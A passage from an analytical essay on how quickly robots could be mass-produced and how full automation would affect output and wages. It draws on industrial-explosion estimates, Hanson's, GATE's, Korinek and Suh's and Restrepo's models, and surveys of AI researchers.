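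Unitree is the best evidence that prices can fall before robots are made in the millions. Its gross margin was about 60% in 2025, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). If that margin applies to its humanoids, the average one cost only about $10,000 to make, even though Unitree made a few thousand a year and not the millions in Todd's calculation. But these are mostly small robots that can't do a factory worker's job, and researchers bought most of them.

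Even a robot that works well and makes money may spread slowly. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker describes a robot company whose hardware was good enough, but whose machines still weren't everywhere six years later. The speaker suspects the causes were poor reliability, the labour needed for repairs and thin profits.

### Robots that build robots

All the growth rates so far assume that people build the robots. If robots could do every job in the supply chain, including mining the ore and building the factories, a larger robot workforce could build still more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion, and they estimated its initial pace in two ways in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025).

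One estimate of how fast factories could multiply compares the value they add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all the added value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. With better management by AI, the estimate falls to a year or less. But much of manufacturing makes food, medicines and other products that can't be used to build factories, and the calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on.

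Their other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive per hour as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year and repay a $100,000 construction cost in five months. Building new factories that quickly would be very expensive, so they lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, then shorten it again because AI would replace the people who now plan and manage production. They trust this method less. They give the initial doubling time as about a year in one place and a few years in another.

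Binder's calculation covers the mines and power stations. It uses American input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds. Binder replaces each industry's workers with robots and computers, then finds the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they produced. The full model, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives a continuous growth rate of 0.788 a year when factories run at emergency levels, which implies a doubling time of about ten and a half months.

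The doubling time depends little on the price of robots. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, it rises to just over two years, even if factories run no harder than they do now. Reinvesting half the output instead of all of it makes the doubling time 20 months, and replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power brings it closer to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* finds that cheaper buildings and production methods suited to free labour could cut it to between four and eight months.

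These rates apply to an economy already devoted to machinery and metals. Today's economy mostly makes consumer goods and services, so Binder expects total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years, at or above the upper end of Denain and Rivière's estimates.

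Industry averages can hide a shortage of one part. A reader of Binder's longer model argued that output of the most advanced chips might be hard to double every year at any price. The reply was that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs and that more spending could make up for long lead times, but that a bottleneck could still be hidden inside a larger sector. The same problem applies to reducers, because a table that records machinery in dollars can't show a shortage of one kind of gear. Such shortages are likely to matter most in the first few years, before new suppliers appear.

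Binder also considers what happens if people still have to do one task in twenty. Workers could move to that task from the other nineteen, so output could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short again. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task and live where it needs doing. All these calculations also assume robots that can do nearly everything a worker does, which today's robots can't. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

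Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become easier to make. They note that in the American economy as a whole, three doublings of production have typically halved costs, and that halving the cost of a robot would double the rate at which robots multiply. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. The comparison shows that physics allows fast copying, but not that machines needing steelworks and chip plants could do it.

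### People working under AI direction

Some of these limits might ease before robots become capable. The first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe needs only AI that can plan and explain. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch what they did, advise them in real time and coordinate large projects. They estimate that better individual performance would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The combined increase, rounded down, is about tenfold.

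The tenfold figure is probably too high. It depends on advice closing most of the gap between average and top firms, but top firms often have better equipment and easier markets as well as better managers. It also depends on the gains not overlapping, but good firms may be productive partly because they have good workers. And some office workers couldn't or wouldn't take up manual work.

A smaller gain would still help robot production, especially where know-how is scarce. AI could teach new suppliers to machine reducers accurately, find faults on a production line and schedule construction so that crews wait less. It could help Western builders approach Chinese construction times, although planning authorities would still have to approve the sites. It would do less to increase the supply of grinding machines, magnets and electricity, because a large increase would require more machine-tool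 plants, mines and power stations.

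## Whether robots that could do all work would do it: economic models and surveys

Even if factories made millions of capable robots, people might still do much of the work. "Robots could do all work" can mean that machines can do every task, that they would do it more cheaply than people, that employers would use them, or that the people they serve would accept them.

No robot today can do the job of a care assistant in a nursing home, who helps residents out of bed, washes and dresses them, and notices when one seems unwell. If a $113,000 robot could do the job at human speed, it would cost about $17 an hour running 20 hours a day, compared with $30 for a worker, so a large home would save money. A small home with only 2,000 hours of work a year would pay about $44 an hour for the same robot, so keeping its staff would be cheaper.

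The large home might not buy the robot either. Its insurer will ask who pays if the robot drops a resident, and the regulator may require a minimum number of human staff. Some residents would refuse to let a machine wash them, while others might prefer it to a stranger, but the home or the regulator can overrule their preferences.

Full automation requires only that machines be able to do the work and do it more cheaply than people, but the first can come long before the second. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a study by Maja Svanberg and colleagues of visual tasks that computers could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of this work for decades, even if the cost of automating it halved every year.

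### Machines that help workers before they replace them

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's argument in 1998, modeled the effect of machine intelligence on workers in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the model, computers at first do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. This makes human work more valuable, because each job done well raises the value of the others. As computers get cheaper, they eventually cost less than workers and start to take over human jobs, just as cars replaced horses after better carriages had made horses more useful.

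In Hanson's simplest version, the economy's growth rate is

(technology growth + labour share × population growth + computer share × yearly fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − capital share − computer share).

The shares measure how much each input contributes to production. Hanson uses 25% for labour, 50% for ordinary capital and 2% for computers. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year. Before machines replace workers, growth is

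(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year.

Once they can, labour's 25% moves to the computers, whose number isn't limited by the birth rate:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, so a wage of $30 an hour would be $7.50 after four years and less than $1 after ten. People could still get richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, because their income would come from owning machines.

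Hanson calls these settings conservative because AI does not speed up technology in this version. But he also assumes that new machines appear instantly and never wear out, which makes growth too fast. The result is also sensitive to other choices. If technology improves with production experience, lowering labour's share from 25% to 24.1% cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

### Tasks that hold back the rest

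Hanson's jump in growth depends on machines taking over nearly everything. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines what happens when they don't. If tasks depend on one another, the essential tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth, however good machines become at the others.

In an example from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, workers are spread evenly over all tasks, and machines then do a third of the tasks in unlimited quantity. Output rises only 2.25-fold, because people must still do the other two-thirds. By the same formula, automating half the tasks multiplies output by 4, and automating 90% multiplies it by 100. If the displaced workers can all move to the remaining tasks, the three multiples become 3.4, 8 and 1,000.

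These figures are for one assumed degree of dependence between tasks. With *GATE*'s default setting, which makes tasks depend on one another slightly more, automating a third of them raises output only 1.9-fold. So robots could do most jobs in an economy without causing explosive growth, and automating the last few tasks would matter far more than automating the first few.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a change in American data. His main question was how easily computers can replace other inputs. If the price of computers halves and firms buy three times as many, spending on them rises by 50%. If firms buy only one and a half times as many, spending falls by a quarter, and computers become a smaller part of the economy even as they improve. If a singularity is approaching, then, the share of income going to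 capital should rise, computers and software should make up a growing share of capital, and productivity should grow faster.

Most of Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity were negative. Productivity growth had not sped up. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that the singularity would still be about a century away if the trend continued. The data predate today's AI systems, so they don't cover the last few years. Such tests may also give little warning. In Hanson's model, growth stays at 4.3% until machines become cheaper than workers.

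### What happens to wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) work out when wages would rise and when they would collapse. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below some point in this ranking at any given time, and only people can do the rest.

The table shows one of their examples, recalculated from their formula. In this example, machine capacity is ten times labour, and the tasks depend heavily on one another. A value of 1 is the level with no automation.

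| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over some tasks, and workers concentrate on the others, which are still needed for output to grow. Once more than about 83% of tasks are automated, too many workers are competing for the tasks that remain. At 91%, some of them have to do work that machines also do, and they earn no more than it costs to use a machine. Wages fall by about 85% while output keeps rising, and they reach their lowest point while people are still doing the last 9% of tasks.

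In practice, the amount of machinery grows too, which makes workers scarcer again. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With the values Korinek and Suh use, the stock of machines eventually grows by 18% a year. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and falls to 6% when they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18% each year, investment is too slow to offset automation and wages collapse.

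All of this assumes that some tasks always remain for people. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse, however much people invest. Korinek and Suh justify such a limit on the grounds that the brain's computing power is finite, citing Carlsmith. Any finite figure is enough, as in the first step of the hardware argument. It's hard to see how people could do tasks of unlimited difficulty with finite brains, so the case in which tasks never run out makes more sense as a description of work that law or custom reserves for people, which Korinek and Suh also suggest.

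*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) simulates full automation in 20 years and in 5, a range taken from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the five-year case, wages collapse after about three years. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long series of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make workers scarce again.

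Other assumptions can reverse these results. If a tenth of production depends on a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, wages eventually fall even when tasks never run out. If AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again after a collapse because everything becomes more productive.

### Wages tied to computing power

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages but agrees that workers will receive a shrinking share of income. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), he assumes that AGI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, must expand for the economy to keep growing. The rest, which he calls supplementary work, includes crafts, hospitality and perhaps judging court cases.

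In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Machines may not do some supplementary work, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as a finding that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo makes the weaker claim that much of today's work "may never be automated", and which jobs count as supplementary depends on what people will want in future.

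Workers who kept their jobs could still see their pay fall. A worker's long-run wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If a care assistant had to be paid more than that, the nursing home would use a machine instead.

Restrepo argues that workers as a group will still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so nobody could hire them all for less. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy and the AI economy can outbid it for them.

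Thompson and colleagues also doubt the conclusion because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas workers today already benefit from partial automation. This choice of baseline makes Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's seem further apart than they are. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages end at 1, where they started, so workers lose nothing compared with an economy without automation but lose 85% compared with the peak.

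### What an error in the brain estimate would change

*GATE* uses the brain to set how much computation is needed to run AI on the hardest tasks. It starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, which is about 3×10^22 FLOP a year, and raises this to 10^24 FLOP a year on the grounds that the brain is very efficient. For the easiest tasks it uses 10^15 FLOP a year, based on a program that reads about 20 printed characters a second.

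The model also assumes that a dollar buys enough hardware to do 10^18 FLOP each year. Replacing one worker on the easiest tasks therefore takes a tenth of a cent's worth of chips, while the hardest tasks take $1 million worth. About 30% of the chips wear out each year, so the hardest work would cost $300,000 a year in chips alone. At late-2025 prices, the chips for the hardest tasks would cost about $180,000 instead of $1 million if they used 8-bit numbers.

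The increase from 3×10^22 to 10^24 is a judgement rather than a measurement. Without it, the hardest tasks would need only about $32,000 worth of chips at *GATE*'s price. Carlsmith found more reason to lower the brain estimate than to raise it. *GATE* allows for a hundredfold error in either direction.

The table shows how such errors affect *GATE* and Restrepo's model. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can't be larger than

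(workers × computing power to match each one) ÷ (the same amount + all computing power).

The last column shows the computing power needed to lower this limit to 10%, compared with the 6×10^22 operations a second of the world's AI chips in mid-2026. It assumes 3.6 billion workers, *GATE*'s figure for the world labour force.

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Chips to replace one worker on the hardest tasks (*GATE*) | Computing power that limits labour's share to 10% (Restrepo) |
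|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | $10,000 | 5 times today's |
| 10^14 | $100,000 | 54 times |
| 10^15 | $1 million | 540 times |
| 10^16 | $10 million | 5,400 times |
| 10^17 | $100 million | 54,000 times |

These errors look enormous in dollars, but they would move the forecast dates by only about two to twelve years. *GATE* starts with hardware improving by 27.5% a year and software by 70%, so a tenfold error moves the date by two to three years and a hundredfold error by five or six. If only chip prices improved, at the recent rate of 49% a year, the delays would be about six and twelve years. In Korinek and Suh's model, the date when machines pass the most difficult human task would slip by the same amounts if the level of difficulty they can handle rose by 49% a year. In Restrepo's model, the world's computing power would grow tenfold in 2.4 years if it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, though Epoch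 AI doubts that it can.

*GATE*'s assumption about training matters more. It sets the training compute for full automation at about 3×10^36 FLOP, a figure from Cotra's biological anchors. Cotra's figures assumed 2020 methods, but *GATE* measures training compute by 2025 methods and doesn't seem to adjust for the difference. If algorithms improved sixfold a year in between, the figure is almost 8,000 times too high, which is a bigger error than the hundredfold allowance for the brain.

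The chip prices of late 2025 don't give the wages that Restrepo's model predicts, because chips would be worth far more if they could do a worker's job. At those prices, 10^15 operations a second cost about 30 cents an hour, 10^16 cost $3 and 10^17 cost $30. In the model, the wage doesn't change if the estimates of computing power are wrong by the same factor for every task. For example, if all work takes ten times as much computing power as expected, each chip also produces a tenth as much.

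A worker whose job takes ten times as much computing power as another's would earn ten times as much. If Moravec was right that seeing and moving take more computation than reasoning, a care assistant might earn more than an accountant.

For physical jobs, computing may be a small part of the cost. It accounts for about 30 cents of the care robot's $17 an hour. If that estimate were ten times too low, the robot would cost about $20 an hour, still less than the worker's $30. If it were a hundred times too low, the robot would cost about $47, and the nursing home would keep its staff.

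The estimate of the brain's computing power also affects how suddenly the change would come. Restrepo describes a gradual transition, where the programs exist but firms have to wait for enough computing power, and an abrupt one, where chips are plentiful and each new program replaces workers as soon as it works. If matching a brain takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, there are already enough AI chips to match billions of workers, so the change would probably be abrupt. If it takes 10^17, firms would have to wait for more chips even after the programs were ready.

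### Work that people might keep

Some work may be valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where spectators care about human effort and achievement. Hanson allowed for customers who want a human to serve them, perhaps for status. If this preference keeps labour's share at 5% instead of zero, the economy still doubles every 27 months, and wages rise along with output.

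Restrepo replies that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He asks readers to imagine an AI therapist that knows them perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and doubts they would insist on a person. This reply is more convincing for therapy than for sport. A patient wants to feel better, and a machine might achieve that, but more computing power can't turn a robot race into a human one. Many jobs provide both a practical result and human contact. A nursing home resident wants to be clean and safe, which a robot might manage, but may also want company from someone who chose to come.

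Shiller expects that the spread of person-like AI systems will depend heavily on how comfortable people are with them, and that only a small share of these systems will be robots.

Law and liability could protect more jobs than taste does. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society may choose to reserve for humans, such as those of judges and priests, "nostalgic jobs". If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. They also simulated a government that slows automation to maximize wage growth. In their 20-year scenario, the government doesn't need to act until year 14. After that, wages keep rising instead of collapsing, but the country eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

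A cost that large would create strong pressure to change the rules. Korinek and Suh add that human judges may become hard to defend if machines prove much fairer. Rules could still last a long time where the people they protect can vote. The rules could also delay automation in one country while another goes ahead.

Economists often raise a different objection, based on comparative advantage. A country can gain from trade even with a partner that is better at everything, because the partner's time is limited. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the common comparison of AGI and people to people and ants. Even a far superior AI might have some use for people, since the resources it uses for one task can't be used for another.

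The argument correctly shows that people will have work, but not that the work will pay well. Suppose an AI system can translate a page using 10 cents' worth of computing power. A person who translates ten pages an hour could still find work, but would earn less than $1 an hour. Hanson notes that if machines cost less to run than people need to live on, wages could fall below that level too.

Comparative advantage also would not leave whole occupations to people. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets their relative price. If AI left some bottleneck work entirely to people, the supply of that work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the work would become so valuable that machines would be used to do it.

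Restrepo suggests that people could receive income in other ways, either through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the proceeds. A care assistant with such an income might choose to keep visiting residents for little or no pay.

### What experts expect

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when full automation would become possible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply.

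| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The dates for even odds that machines can do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. But an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

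Adoption and acceptance shouldn't explain the gap, because respondents to both questions were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. But they may have thought about these things anyway. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon. Picturing a surgeon at work may have led them to think of emergencies, patients and lawsuits, while "every task" suggests a list of separate skills. Researchers may also know much more about how well AI does on separate tasks, since that is what they usually test.

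The form of the question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach a given level, such as 50%, and others for the chance by a given year. In this series of surveys, answers to the second form have tended to imply later dates.

Rewording the question changes experts' forecasts for full automation by far more than the few years one would expect if they had a settled view. It also makes far more difference than a hundredfold error in the brain estimate, which moves the date by about twelve years even if only chip prices improve. The surveys are better evidence of which way opinion is moving. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, although the questions stayed the same.
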